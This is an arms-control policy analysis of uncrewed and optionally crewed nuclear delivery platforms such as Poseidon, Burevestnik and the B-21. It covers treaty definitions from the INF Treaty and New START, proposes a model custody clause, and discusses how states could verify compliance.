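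"Recoverable" is also less clear than it looks. Loitering munitions are small attack drones that circle before diving into a target. Some, such as Israel's Harop, can reportedly land again if nobody finds a target, so they are destroyed like missiles only when they attack and otherwise return like aircraft. A recovery test therefore needs to cover any vehicle that its owner can recover if it doesn't attack.

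Depp and Scharre also leave "uncrewed platform" undefined. An American official could read their sentence as allowing nuclear weapons on a B-21 whenever two pilots are aboard. A Russian official could reply that any aircraft able to fly without a crew is an uncrewed platform, even with a crew aboard.

The custody test is the best test for vehicles that wait, but it needs an exception for silos, which stay within reach of guards. The test should therefore apply only once a weapon leaves a secured site, which exempts a silo missile until launch. A secured site is a fixed place on land with locks, alarms and guards close enough to respond.

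The autonomy test performs worst. It could allow a nuclear-armed drone to patrol for days as long as an operator kept steering it, even though an adversary would jam the control link. It could also ban a cruise missile that flies for three hours while allowing an identical one that flies for 50 minutes. A stricter threshold would cover every guided missile, while a looser one, limited to weapons that choose their own targets, might cover nothing in the table. Horowitz and colleagues found no evidence in 2019 that Poseidon could select its own target.

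Outsiders can't see a platform's software. Horowitz and colleagues cite a Russian article suggesting that Poseidon might use AI to evade anti-submarine forces, and the naval analyst H. I. Sutton, who expected Poseidon's routes and operating modes to be simple because simple systems are reliable. Even if an inspector could establish what the software does, an engineer could replace it the next day.

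Governments share no definition of "human control" or "human in the loop", according to *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, a study by Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. In talks on autonomous weapons, the United States prefers to speak of human judgement, Britain wants human involvement to vary with the context, and Russia considers it inappropriate to discuss degrees of involvement. A limit on autonomy may still be worth having for launch decisions, where it could cover a system like Perimeter, but using it to define an uncrewed platform would reopen the disagreement over terms.

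### Whether a drone is a missile: the INF dispute

Exempting missiles requires a way to tell a missile from a drone, and the United States and Russia failed for almost two decades to agree on one. Their dispute was over the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, which eliminated American and Soviet land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* (2019) records that the treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019.

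The treaty text kept by the Reagan Library (1987) defines a cruise missile as an "unmanned, self-propelled vehicle" that stays up by aerodynamic lift for most of its flight. The limits applied to any such missile that took off from the ground, had the relevant range and delivered a weapon. The definition does not mention whether the vehicle returns.

An armed Predator drone fits those words quite well. It has wings and an engine but no pilot, takes off from the ground, and can fly much farther than 500 kilometres. From 2001, Russia argued that heavy combat drones fell under the treaty. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Comment by the Information and Press Department on the US Report* (2019) still accused the United States of removing them from the treaty's scope "unilaterally".

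The United States answered that a "missile" is a one-way weapon. Defense Mirror's *US Refutes Russian Allegations of US Noncompliance with INF Treaty* (2017) quotes a State Department fact sheet saying that the INF Treaty does not limit "two-way, reusable, armed" drones. The fact sheet names five American types, including the Predator and the larger Reaper, and adds that Russian firms were also developing armed drones.

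Russia had the better argument on the definition alone, but the rest of the treaty gives more support to the American reading. For instance, under the treaty a cruise missile's range is the distance from launch to the "point of impact" when the missile flies until it runs out of fuel. That makes sense for a weapon that crashes into its target but is odd for an aircraft that lands. The treaty also defines a cruise missile's launcher as a fixed launcher or a vehicle that carries, raises and fires the missile, whereas a Predator drone needs only a runway to take off.

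The two governments never settled the question, and with the treaty gone they have little reason to. Russia has since ended its moratorium on missiles of this range, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Cancels Intermediate-Range Missile Moratorium*.

Under the Russian reading, an armed Predator is a cruise missile, so a rule that exempts cruise missiles would also exempt a Predator carrying a nuclear bomb. The text therefore has to state the difference between one-way and two-way vehicles explicitly rather than rely on the word "missile". Depp and Scharre's wording already does this. It also matches what the United States told Russia about the INF Treaty, so American officials could adopt it without contradicting themselves.

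### Why New START missed Poseidon

New START, the 2010 treaty that limited American and Russian long-range nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, listed the weapons it covered: intercontinental ballistic missiles, submarine-launched ballistic missiles and heavy bombers. The list didn't include Poseidon, which is launched from a submarine but travels underwater and isn't a ballistic missile, or Burevestnik, a ground-launched cruise missile.

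The negotiators had partly anticipated new weapons. If one government believed that the other was developing a new kind of strategic weapon, it could raise the matter in a joint commission, but no limit would follow unless both sides agreed to one.

A 2009 American cable published by WikiLeaks seems to contain some of the draft definitions. The draft defines a cruise missile as "a missile that is" an unmanned, self-propelled vehicle for delivering weapons. The quoted words would have helped the American side in the INF dispute, but they also make the definition circular. The draft defines a deployed heavy bomber as one equipped for nuclear weapons, with an exception for test aircraft. Because that definition doesn't mention a crew, an uncrewed B-21 would have counted the same as one with two pilots.

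Lists are clear, but engineers can build something that isn't on them. A new rule would do better to describe what a state may not do with a nuclear weapon and attach a list of examples the parties already agree on. The description would still apply to a later weapon that resembles none of the examples.

### Treaties against stationing

Two older treaties prohibit leaving nuclear weapons in a place but allow them to pass through it. The 1971 Seabed Treaty bans its parties from emplacing nuclear weapons on the ocean floor, along with structures and "launching installations" specifically designed for them. Sinking a missile container in the middle of the Atlantic would violate the treaty, and so would placing the seabed launcher that Russia has reportedly developed for Poseidon there.

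However, the ban doesn't stop a state from using the seabed within 12 nautical miles of its own coast. Russia could sink a container in shallow Arctic water near its shore without breaking the treaty. France has never joined.

A Poseidon resting on the ocean floor would be harder to classify. When the Seabed Treaty was new, American officials wanted to protect submarines, so they said that a submersible able to navigate above the seabed was like any other ship and did not violate the treaty by anchoring or resting on the bottom. Russia could likewise argue that a Poseidon on the bottom is a parked vessel and that only its container is an installation. The treaty therefore covers the container but perhaps not the drone, and a new rule would have to cover the drone too.

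The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans placing nuclear weapons in orbit or stationing them in space "in any other manner". Ballistic missiles cross space on their way to a target, but nobody treats this as a violation. The Soviet Union almost immediately tested the distinction between crossing space and being stationed there, with a weapon that would enter orbit and come down on its target before completing a full circuit. In November 1967 Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, said the weapon did not break the treaty, because it would not stay in orbit.

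These treaties are good precedents for the custody test because governments, including Moscow and Washington, have already agreed to distinguish a nuclear weapon on its way to a target from one that waits unattended. McNamara's answer also shows how such a rule may weaken, since a weapon can come close to waiting unattended and still be legal.

### What counts as a strike decision

The custody test depends on knowing when someone has decided to attack, and a government could obscure when that happened. Suppose a president sends out a drone with orders to strike at dawn unless the enemy accepts a ceasefire. The president could claim that the decision had already been made and that the drone therefore left human custody legally.

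One test is what happens if nobody sends the vehicle another message. Its owner has made a strike decision if the vehicle then attacks, but not if it keeps circling or goes home. This test works for most cases but gives governments a dangerous incentive. Russia could make a circling Burevestnik legal by programming it to attack whenever no message arrived. The missile would then need an order to stop instead of permission to attack, so a broken radio could start a nuclear war.

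A better test is whether the vehicle, after a strike decision, heads for its target without waiting for another order, an event such as a detected explosion, or a deadline. The president's drone fails because it has to wait for dawn. A Poseidon on a four-day journey passes, even if Moscow can still recall it. The ability to recall an attack is worth preserving, and a rule that treated every recallable attack as undecided would encourage states to remove it.

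A government could still cheat by plotting a very long route. But an adversary that detected the vehicle would have some evidence to cite, which it would not have under a test based on a leader's intentions.

The custody test permits one case that the recovery test forbids, in which an uncrewed B-21 takes off after leaders have ordered an attack, drops its bomb and returns. Logically, the aircraft is then no different from a reusable cruise missile. But a state that wanted this option would have to build, certify and practise with nuclear-armed drones in peacetime, and its neighbours would have to trust that it never sent them on patrol. The rule should therefore combine the tests, using the recovery test to keep nuclear weapons off two-way drones altogether and the custody test to stop one-way vehicles from being sent out to wait for an order to attack.

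### Bombers that can fly either way

A rule on optionally crewed aircraft can restrict either how a state uses them or what it builds. A use rule would let the United States keep the B-21's uncrewed option but would prohibit uncrewed flights with nuclear weapons aboard. A capability rule would prohibit nuclear equipment on any aircraft able to fly without a crew.

The capability rule should give more warning. A state that obeyed it would need months or years to fit its drones for nuclear weapons, while a state that obeyed only a use rule could break that rule within hours by loading a bomb onto an aircraft and flying it without pilots.

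But the capability rule would make the United States choose between the B-21's nuclear role and its uncrewed option. The Air Force has designed every B-21 for both, so the United States would almost certainly refuse. The rule would also unexpectedly cover many ordinary aircraft, because engineers can make them fly without a pilot. The U.S. Air Force has converted retired F-16 fighters into pilotless targets, and NATO air forces have long assigned other F-16s to carry American nuclear bombs.

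Borrowing the INF Treaty's counting rule would make this worse. Under that treaty, if a state had tested or deployed one missile for weapon delivery, every missile of that type counted as a weapon. This stopped either side from claiming that some of its identical missiles were not weapons. The same rule applied to aircraft would count every F-16 as an uncrewed platform because a few of them are target drones.

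States also struggle to prove that they have given up a capability. Under New START, the United States declared that it had converted 41 B-52H bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. The Russian Foreign Ministry complained that it could not confirm this.

Su and colleagues expect blanket bans on capabilities to fail because states want the advantage those capabilities might bring. They suggest rules on behaviour instead, modelled on two Cold War agreements about dangerous military activities and incidents at sea. But they think the wide use of uncrewed aircraft and underwater vehicles in the war in Ukraine shows a need for steps to ensure that such vehicles never carry nuclear weapons.

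The United States might accept a narrower capability rule. The B-21 could keep both its nuclear equipment and its uncrewed option, but a person in the cockpit would have to complete the circuit that releases a nuclear weapon, for example by closing a switch with no remote connection. An uncrewed B-21 could still carry a bomb if someone broke the use rule, but it couldn't drop the bomb until engineers had rewired the aircraft. This would provide some of the warning time while placing little constraint on an air force that says it wants a crew aboard anyway.

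### How many people, and what they must control

American bomber rules require two authorised people. Setting the same minimum in an international text would ban half the nuclear fighters in Europe as well as drones. The F-35A and most F-16s have one seat, and several NATO countries assign one or the other to carry American bombs. French naval pilots fly a single-seat version of the Rafale that carries a nuclear missile.

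The international minimum should therefore be one person aboard, though states could require more for their own platforms. One person protects less well against a rogue pilot than a larger crew would, but can still bring the weapon home if the radio fails.

To count as crewed, an aircraft must have someone on board who can take it over and prevent the weapon's release. Otherwise, a government could put a technician with no controls in the back of a drone and call it crewed. The person on board must also know that the weapon is there. In 2007, a B-52 crew flew nuclear weapons to Louisiana without knowing it.

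The rule should allow ground controls that can stop a nuclear release from a crewed platform, but none that can carry one out. Commanders already withhold the codes that a bomber crew needs, and a remote lock would be another form of the same veto. Remote steering is harmless as long as the pilot can switch it off.

Sometimes the crew will be unable to act. In July 1989 the pilot of a Soviet MiG-23 fighter ejected over Poland because he thought his engine was failing. The aircraft recovered and flew on for about 900 kilometres, across both Germanys and the Netherlands, until it ran out of fuel and crashed into a house in Belgium, killing a teenager. American fighters had intercepted it and found the cockpit empty.

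If that aircraft had carried a nuclear bomb, the Soviet Union would have had an uncrewed nuclear platform over NATO territory without deciding to operate one. A rule shouldn't treat this as a violation or discourage automation that might help. Some F-16s and F-35s have software that pulls the aircraft up if it is about to hit the ground, for example after the pilot has blacked out. In an emergency, the automation should be able to fly the aircraft home or away from people, but not to release the weapon. A state that planned for its crew to bail out mid-flight would still be breaking the rule, because it would have arranged the emergency.

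### Driverless launchers, transport and tests

Most discussion of nuclear drones concerns aircraft and submarines, but driverless trucks already launch missiles. The U.S. Marine Corps has an anti-ship missile launcher on a vehicle with no cab, which troops steer remotely or set to follow another vehicle. It carries only conventional missiles. Russia, China and North Korea keep many of their nuclear missiles on large trucks, which would be an obvious use for the technology. The United States has no truck-mounted nuclear missiles, although Su and colleagues cite a 2024 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory report that argues for mobile missiles as a backup if new sensors make submarines easier to find.

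The INF Treaty's definitions of a launcher don't mention a driver, so a driverless launcher would still have counted as one. A custody rule should depend on whether people are near enough to reach the weapon. A driverless launcher with guards in the next vehicle is hardly less secure than one with a driver, because if the communications link fails, the truck can stop and the guards can walk over to it. This is a good reason to count close escorts as crew on land, but not in the air, where a pilot flying alongside can only watch or shoot. The rule should prohibit a driverless launcher alone in a forest, since nobody is close enough to secure it.

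Transport raises the same issue. A rule written only for launch platforms would not cover a cargo drone that carried bombs between two bases. If the drone strayed across a border, its bombs would be just as lost as those on a launch platform. The INF Treaty had a separate category for missiles in transit, which had to arrive within 25 days and whose movement each side reported to the other afterwards. A custody rule needs no such category because it requires a person to accompany any weapon that leaves a secured site, whether the weapon is going on patrol or to a repair shop.

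Tests deserve more latitude, because nearly all of them involve no nuclear warhead. States test cruise missiles constantly, and a rule that interfered would lose support for no benefit. The exception is a test that rehearses the prohibited act. Before an air force certifies a new aircraft to carry nuclear bombs, it usually has the aircraft drop dummies of the same shape and weight. A drone that does this with nobody aboard is most likely being prepared for a nuclear role, and a ban on such drops would make it much harder to certify for that role. The INF Treaty exempted some test launches from launchers that were used only for tests and looked different from operational ones. A similar exemption for dummy drops would mostly help a state that wanted to prepare openly for a nuclear role.

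### A model clause

The following text combines the custody and recovery tests and could be a starting point for a treaty or, with small changes, a national policy.

Outside a secured site on land, a party shall keep at least one authorised person in physical control of each nuclear weapon until someone with authority over nuclear use has ordered an attack with it on a specified target. An order that makes the weapon wait for a further order, an event or a set time is not an order to attack. A person is in physical control if they know the weapon is there, can prevent its use, and are on board or, on land, in close escort. Even after an order to attack, a party shall not carry a nuclear weapon outside such a site on a recoverable aircraft or vessel with nobody on board. A party shall not equip a recoverable aircraft or vessel to release a nuclear weapon without an action by someone on board,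 or test it for that purpose with a dummy weapon. An unplanned emergency that leaves nobody in control is not a breach if the automatic systems cannot release the weapon.

| Phrase | Reason |
|---|---|
| "Outside a secured site on land" | Exempts silos and storage bunkers, but not containers on the seabed |
| "at least one authorised person" | Allows single-seat nuclear fighters |
| "each nuclear weapon" | Covers cargo drones and driverless trucks as well as bombers |
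| "someone with authority over nuclear use" | Prevents a computer or a local commander without that authority from making the strike decision |
| "on a specified target" | Rules out sending a weapon to search for something to attack |
| "a further order, an event or a set time" | Covers a waiting Poseidon, a circling Burevestnik and the drone that strikes at dawn |
| "recoverable aircraft or vessel" | Avoids the INF dispute by leaving out the word "missile", and includes undersea drones |
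| "with nobody on board" | Lets an optionally crewed bomber carry nuclear weapons when it has a crew |
| "even after an order to attack" | Removes the excuse for keeping a fleet of nuclear-armed drones at home |
| "without an action by someone on board" | Adds some delay before a state could break the rule with an optionally crewed bomber |
| "with a dummy weapon" | Stops rehearsals but leaves ordinary missile tests alone |
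| "in close escort" | Permits a driverless launcher that travels with guards |
| "knows that the weapon is there" | Excludes a crew that is carrying nuclear weapons by mistake |
| "unplanned" | Stops a state from ordering its crew to bail out and calling it an accident |

Under this clause, Russia could still fire a Poseidon straight at a port, and the United States could still fly an uncrewed B-21 on a conventional raid. Both would object much more strongly to a text that prohibited these uses. The phrase "a set time" is the most likely to cause trouble, because planners often delay one missile so that several arrive together. Negotiators may need to allow a delay of a few minutes, and they should specify the limit in the text.

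## Checking whether states comply

An uncrewed bomber and a crewed one can look identical from outside, so other governments would have to judge compliance indirectly, from equipment, buildings, flights and submarines. How much they learn depends mostly on whether the owner allows inspections.

### A bomber seen from outside

The best commercial satellites can pick out objects about 30 centimetres across, and intelligence satellites probably do better. Analysts can count bombers parked in the open, identify their type and notice a new bunker. They can't tell from satellite images whether anyone is in the cockpit, and stealth bombers spend much of their time under shelters.

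Checking for crew equipment identifies only drones built without a cockpit, because an optionally crewed bomber has windows, ejection seats and an oxygen supply whether or not a crew is aboard. Someone close enough can look inside, as American fighter pilots did in 1989 when they found the runaway MiG-23 empty.

The wiring and attachments that let an aircraft carry nuclear weapons are inside it, where only an inspector can check them. Nuclear storage bunkers are easier to identify because they usually have thick earth covers, double fences and a guard force, which analysts can recognise in photographs. These features show that a base can hold nuclear weapons, but not which aircraft will carry them or whether those aircraft will have a crew aboard.

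A radiation detector can find a warhead only from nearby. In July 1989, American scientists held a detector against a missile launcher on the Soviet cruiser Slava, in the Black Sea, and identified the warhead inside. A Soviet team detected its neutrons from a helicopter several tens of metres away. An inspector beside a parked drone could also detect a warhead unless the owner had shielded it, but a satellite would be too far away.

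Flight tests without a crew may be easier to detect, because an air force is likely to close airspace and send up a chase aircraft. But it can do most of the testing with pilots aboard. In 2023 the U.S. Air Force let machine-learning software fly the X-62A, a modified F-16, in practice dogfights. Pilots sat aboard, ready to take over, so from the ground the aircraft would have looked like an ordinary two-seat fighter.

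### Counting Poseidon's carriers

Outsiders can count the submarines that carry Poseidon far more reliably than the weapons themselves, because a submarine takes years to build and satellites can photograph it when it leaves the construction hall at Severodvinsk.

Launch tubes for Poseidon are harder to count than those for ballistic missiles. A ballistic missile submarine has its hatches in rows along the top of the hull, where analysts can count them in satellite images when they are open. Poseidon's tubes appear to be in the bow, behind doors that are normally under water, which helps explain why published counts of the Belgorod's tubes disagree. An inspector could count them while the submarine is in dry dock.

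Even an agreed number of tubes gives only the maximum number of weapons the submarines can carry. To learn the actual number, analysts would have to watch the loading. A weapon that large needs a heavy crane, a strong pier and a guarded store nearby. Russian state media reported in 2023 that the navy was building shore facilities for these submarines in Kamchatka, on the Pacific coast, so there should be places to watch. But Russia could load under a roof, and a closed tube looks the same whether it is full or empty. A metre of water stops nearly all neutrons, so a radiation detector is useless for checking a submerged tube.

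The model clause would forbid leaving a Poseidon at sea to wait for orders. Inspectors could check compliance by counting the weapons in a submarine's tubes before it sailed and after it returned. New START inspectors counted warheads on submarine missiles in port, so the idea has a precedent. But the Khabarovsk can reportedly stay out for months, so the second count might come long after the crew had left a weapon in the ocean. Russia could also say that it had fired the missing weapon in a test.

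After launch, there is very little to observe. Underwater microphones might hear a Poseidon travelling at 60 knots, but one that drifts or rests on the bottom makes almost no noise. North Korea's Haeil is even harder to count because there is no carrier submarine to watch.

### How New START separated nuclear bombers from conventional ones

New START allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and a total of 700 deployed missiles and nuclear-capable bombers. Each bomber counted as one warhead, however many it could carry. The United States wanted to keep most of its B-52s flying, so it had to make some of them unable to carry nuclear weapons and convince Russia that they no longer could.

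A state could remove a bomber from the count by eliminating or converting it. Elimination was crude and easy to check. For example, the U.S. Air Force planned to cut the tails off its retired B-52Gs, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Conversion left the aircraft in service. The owner devised a method, showed the other side the first converted aircraft at an exhibition and identified each bomber by its serial number. Major General William Chambers, then responsible for nuclear integration on the Air Force staff, told the magazine that both parties had to approve the method.

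Each country could also make up to 18 inspections a year, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). Ten were for bases with deployed weapons, and eight were for other sites, including those with converted equipment.

A 2018 Russian letter describes the B-52 work. Technicians removed a connection box and the switch that enabled the nuclear codes, and bolted a plate over where the switch had been. They then removed cable connectors and capped the loose wires, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. The Air Force had earlier altered the B-1 more heavily, welding a metal sleeve into the mounting points so that they could no longer take nuclear cruise missile pylons.

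The B-52s also needed a difference that people could see from outside. Before the work began, Lieutenant General Stephen Wilson, then head of Global Strike Command, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that a visible box would mark the modified aircraft. But TWZ reports that the distinguishing mark is now on the unmodified, nuclear-capable B-52Hs, which have a prominent antenna on each side of the rear fuselage.

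The marks worked well enough for people with no official access. *Nuclear-Capable B-52H Stratofortress Bombers* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2024) used photographs and serial numbers to classify all 76 active aircraft, 75 of them with high confidence. This was possible only because the treaty had obliged the Air Force to make the difference visible. The paper warned that the United States could remove the marks or change the numbering.

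The totals changed over the years, partly because aircraft crashed and others came out of storage to replace them.

| Date | Active, nuclear-capable | Active, conventional only | Stored, conventional only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan in 2015 | 46, one of them still under restoration | 30 | 12 |
| March 2017, conversions complete | 46 | 29 | 12 |
| 2021 to 2024 | 46 | 30 | 10 |

The official plan, according to the 307th Bomb Wing's *AFGSC completes first New START bomber conversion*, was to convert 30 operational B-52s and 12 non-operational ones. One of the 30 crashed in May 2016, which left 41. *After New START* (Scappatura and Tanter, 2026) describes those 41 as 30 active aircraft, ten in storage and one lost in an accident. But the Nautilus Institute's *B-52H Fleet Structure and New START Treaty-related Armament Capability Changes, 2008-2024* (2024) dates the crash to before the conversions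 were complete, and identifies the 41st aircraft as one that the Air Force dismantled in 2021 to use as a model for fitting new equipment. The Nautilus account is more convincing because its yearly figures add up.

In 2018 Russia complained that it couldn't confirm the conversions. Scappatura and Tanter think the complaint was about electronics in the weapons bay rather than counting. The inspection rules gave Russia no way to test those electronics, so inspectors could see that the switch was gone but couldn't confirm that the aircraft would stay non-nuclear.

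American officials have since more or less confirmed that the work is easy to undo. The Air Force estimated that restoring about 30 bombers would cost $4.5 million, or about $150,000 each, and an official in the B-52 programme called the job "relatively easy" in Defense News' *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (2024). Congressman Adam Smith, who opposed the idea, expected it to cost much more.

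An inspector who can't be sure about a bomber's wiring can still learn something from the number of weapons in storage, because a bomber restored to a nuclear role needs nuclear weapons to carry. The Air Force's 76 nuclear-capable B-52s could in theory carry 1,520 nuclear cruise missiles, but Scappatura and Tanter cite an estimate that it has only about 500.

### Since 5 February 2026

Most of this system had stopped working before the treaty expired. The pandemic halted inspections in 2020 and they never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023. When New START lapsed on 5 February 2026, the legal limits ended, along with the ban on interfering with the other side's satellites or hiding weapons from them. The satellites remain, as do the marks on the B-52s for as long as the Air Force keeps them.

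An American law passed in December 2024 allows the Air Force to restore the converted bombers. If the administration chose to do so, work would begin within 30 days of the treaty's expiry and finish by the end of 2029. Soon after the expiry, Global Strike Command told TWZ that it could convert the whole fleet "if directed by the President".

Diplomacy has produced little to replace the treaty. Russia had offered to keep to the treaty's numerical limits for a year, without inspections. Days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, discussed a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, Коммерсантъ reported that the two sides were not talking at all, and that Washington had shown no interest in the Russian offer because it wanted a better agreement that included China.

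Donald Trump, Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin met in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. Their declaration promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, according to Chinese and Russian officials quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks* (2026). The next day Sergei Ryabkov, Russia's deputy foreign minister, said there were no grounds to say formal talks were starting, either with the United States alone or with China as well, Kommersant reported. A week after the summit, the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said no separate three-way consultations were scheduled yet, though the foreign ministries could arrange next steps themselves, according to the Russian news agency Bashinform.

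ECFR's *From declaration to feasibility*, an analysis from a European think tank, notes that Washington and Moscow still follow some Cold War risk-reduction measures, such as warning each other before certain missile launches and keeping communication centres staffed day and night. ECFR proposes extending the launch warnings to include China and setting up a similar centre there. A more ambitious step would be for each of the three countries to voluntarily limit itself to 700 deployed missiles and bombers.

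None of these measures would reveal whether a bomber has a crew. But the communication centres would help if a nuclear-armed aircraft strayed. Negotiators could also widen launch warnings to cover tests of Poseidon or Burevestnik, so that other governments would at least know when and where to watch.

### Software after the inspectors leave

New START's inspectors checked that a switch had been removed, but an uncrewed mode could be mostly code. Scharre and Lamberth (2022) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* that a "smart" weapon may look the same as a "dumb" one, because its sensors may be visible but its algorithms are not. Inspectors could ask to examine the software. But if software is the only difference between a permitted weapon and a banned one, the owner can install a different version after the inspectors leave. It can do this across a whole fleet much faster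 than it could build missiles.

One possible remedy is intrusive inspection. Inspectors might record a digital fingerprint of a B-21's flight software and compare it with a new one on their next visit. The fingerprint is a short number computed from the code, and changing even one character of the code changes it. But this means every routine update would change it too. A dishonest owner could also have the computer report the approved version's fingerprint while running different software. And the United States would have to let a rival examine software from a highly secret bomber.

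Scharre and Lamberth mention possible ways around this, including continuous monitoring for changes, methods of checking software without revealing it, and building the restriction into hardware. A hardware restriction suits a bomber best. If only a cockpit switch can release a nuclear weapon, an inspector can check the wires and put a tamper-evident seal on the panel, of the kind the International Atomic Energy Agency already relies on at nuclear sites. The owner would then have to send a technician to each aircraft to defeat the restriction, and a broken seal might reveal the change. Russia's objection to the B-52 conversions suggests it would still worry about hidden wiring, so the seal would have to cover every route to the release circuit.

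States could instead restrict features that are easy to see and hard to change, such as size, endurance or payload. Several Cold War treaties restricted whole classes of missiles, conventional ones included, because it was too hard to tell which had nuclear warheads. A similar rule could keep all large drones without cockpits away from nuclear bases. That would work against a purpose-built nuclear drone but not against a B-21, which has a cockpit. The United States would refuse a rule broad enough to include the B-21.

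Rules on behaviour are more promising for bombers that can fly with or without a crew. States could agree that their nuclear-capable bombers will answer radio calls and let intercepting pilots see the crew. But a remote operator can answer a radio, and Scharre and Lamberth warn that an owner can also change a machine's behaviour with an update.

A limit on flight time would be harder to get around. If states agreed that nuclear-capable bombers would land within 48 hours, slightly more than the longest B-2 mission, a longer flight would break the rule whether or not anyone was aboard. Observers who lost track of a stealth bomber might still notice the tankers that kept refuelling it. The limit wouldn't expose a short uncrewed flight, but it would rule out the long flights that make uncrewed bombers attractive for nuclear patrols.

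Scharre and Lamberth also suggest restricting advanced chips. This has little bearing on bombers, since an aircraft can fly itself on modest computers.

More recent work hasn't solved the software problem. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which inspectors can check using physical measurements. Under the INF Treaty, for example, inspectors measured neutrons to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Nothing comparable exists for AI. Researchers are studying what happens inside neural networks, but their methods don't yet produce evidence that experts would generally accept.

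Fujimoto and Benz focus mainly on the most advanced AI models. A bomber's autopilot could be much simpler, and engineers can test simple code more thoroughly, but the owner could replace it just as quickly as an advanced model. For now, drafters should prefer limits that inspectors can check with a meter, a seal or a radiation detector.

### A crewed-only bomber gets an uncrewed nuclear mode

Suppose a state promises that its new bomber will carry nuclear weapons only when a crew is aboard. Inspectors examine the cockpit switch and certify the aircraft. The state then secretly prepares the bomber to fly nuclear missions without a crew.

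| Step | What other states might see |
|---|---|
| Write and install the flight software | Nothing |
| Test the software with pilots aboard | Ordinary flights |
| Add a remote connection to the release circuit | Nothing from outside, but inspectors might find a broken seal |
| Build a ground control station | Buildings and antennas that would also suit conventional drones |
| Fly the bomber empty | Possibly closed airspace and a chase aircraft |
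| Drop dummy nuclear bombs with nobody aboard | Activity at a test range, though the dummy may be hard to identify |
| Rewrite the nuclear safety rules and train staff | Published documents in some countries, nothing in others |
| Load a real weapon and take off empty | Perhaps a convoy from the bunker, but not the empty cockpit |

Only the test drops of dummy weapons point clearly to a nuclear role, and a state in a hurry could skip them. It would then be trusting a real weapon to a system it had never fully tested, which most air forces would be very reluctant to do.

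How much warning others get depends on where the state starts. A state that has never flown a large aircraft without a crew will probably need years, giving others several chances to notice. The B-52 gives a rough idea of how long even a simple change can take. Congress allowed nearly four years to restore some 30 of the bombers, and the Air Force normally plans the B-52's major maintenance two years ahead. But those are peacetime schedules, and work on a single aircraft could take much less time.

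A state that already flies the bomber without a crew on conventional missions has done most of the preparation for uncrewed nuclear missions legally and in the open. It still has to change the wiring, approve the procedures and train people. That work might take months, or only weeks in an emergency, and could all happen inside a hangar. If the state has finished it in secret, other governments may have only a few hours' warning, while the weapon is loaded and the bomber is prepared for take-off.

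Warning time also shrinks while governments work out what they have seen. Suppose the conversion takes twelve months and the first suspicious flight comes in month eight. If analysts need three months to agree on what it means, their government has one month left to respond.

Regular patrols would be much harder to hide than one flight. Even with 80-hour flights, keeping one aircraft in the air all year would take about 110 flights. If outsiders had a 2 per cent chance of discovering that nobody was aboard any given flight, independently of the others, they would have about an 89 per cent chance of finding out at least once in a year. The 2 per cent figure is illustrative, and a state with good security could lower it. Even so, a government would find it difficult to keep a permanent second-strike drone force secret, though it might manage to hide an option kept for a single crisis.

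### A pledge that nobody can inspect

Without inspections, other governments would have to rely on intelligence, budgets, published rules and leaks. These sources work better for some countries than for others. Outsiders can read the American two-person rule for bombers, so foreign analysts would probably notice if the B-21's safety rules dropped it or the Air Force stopped publishing those rules. They have no comparable public document for Russian or Chinese bombers.

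Finding no sign of a violation is more reassuring when cheating would be likely to leave one. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a state is breaking its pledge. If a violation would produce visible signs 90 per cent of the time, a search that finds none should lower the estimate to about 1 per cent. If it would produce signs only 30 per cent of the time, the estimate should fall only to about 7 per cent. Regular drone patrols are closer to the first case, and a few Poseidons waiting under the ocean are closer to the second.

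The largest unverified nuclear pledges so far have had a mixed record. In the autumn of 1991, George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each promised to withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, without inspections. Both countries removed a great many, but American officials later accused Russia of not fully keeping its promise. Russia denied this, and outsiders can still only estimate how many of these weapons it kept.

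## Choosing the form of the commitment and winning agreement

The United States, Britain, France and China have each promised, in different words, to keep people in control of the use of nuclear weapons. A drafter can build on these promises, but none clearly forbids a nuclear-armed drone on patrol.

### What governments have promised since 2022

The best-known promise of human control is in the Pentagon's Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022. Britain had made a similar promise that June in its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy. The same summer, the United States, Britain and France also promised human control in a joint working paper submitted to the conference reviewing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Shanahan (2025), a retired American general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* that the working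 paper doesn't mention AI.

American diplomats then tried to get other countries to make the same promise. According to Shanahan, the State Department's original draft of a declaration on military AI contained almost the same sentence about nuclear weapons, but the final version did not mention them. More than 40 other countries endorsed that version in November 2023.

China accepted a narrower version of the promise after declining a broader one. In September 2024, 60 of the 100 countries at a summit in Seoul adopted a non-binding text on keeping nuclear weapons under human control, according to GZERO Media's *China’s nuclear noncommitment* (2024). The text covered the decision to use nuclear weapons and the actions that inform that decision and carry it out. China attended but did not adopt it. Two months later, Xi Jinping and Joe Biden agreed on a sentence that covers only the decision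 to use nuclear weapons.

Congress also declared a policy on AI and nuclear safeguards in the defence authorisation act that became law in December 2024, but it doesn't ban any weapon or withhold any money.

| Commitment | Date | Central words | Does it forbid a nuclear-armed drone on patrol? |
|---|---|---|---|
| British Defence AI Strategy | June 2022 | "human political control of our nuclear weapons is maintained at all times" | Probably not, because ministers could exercise political control from a distance |
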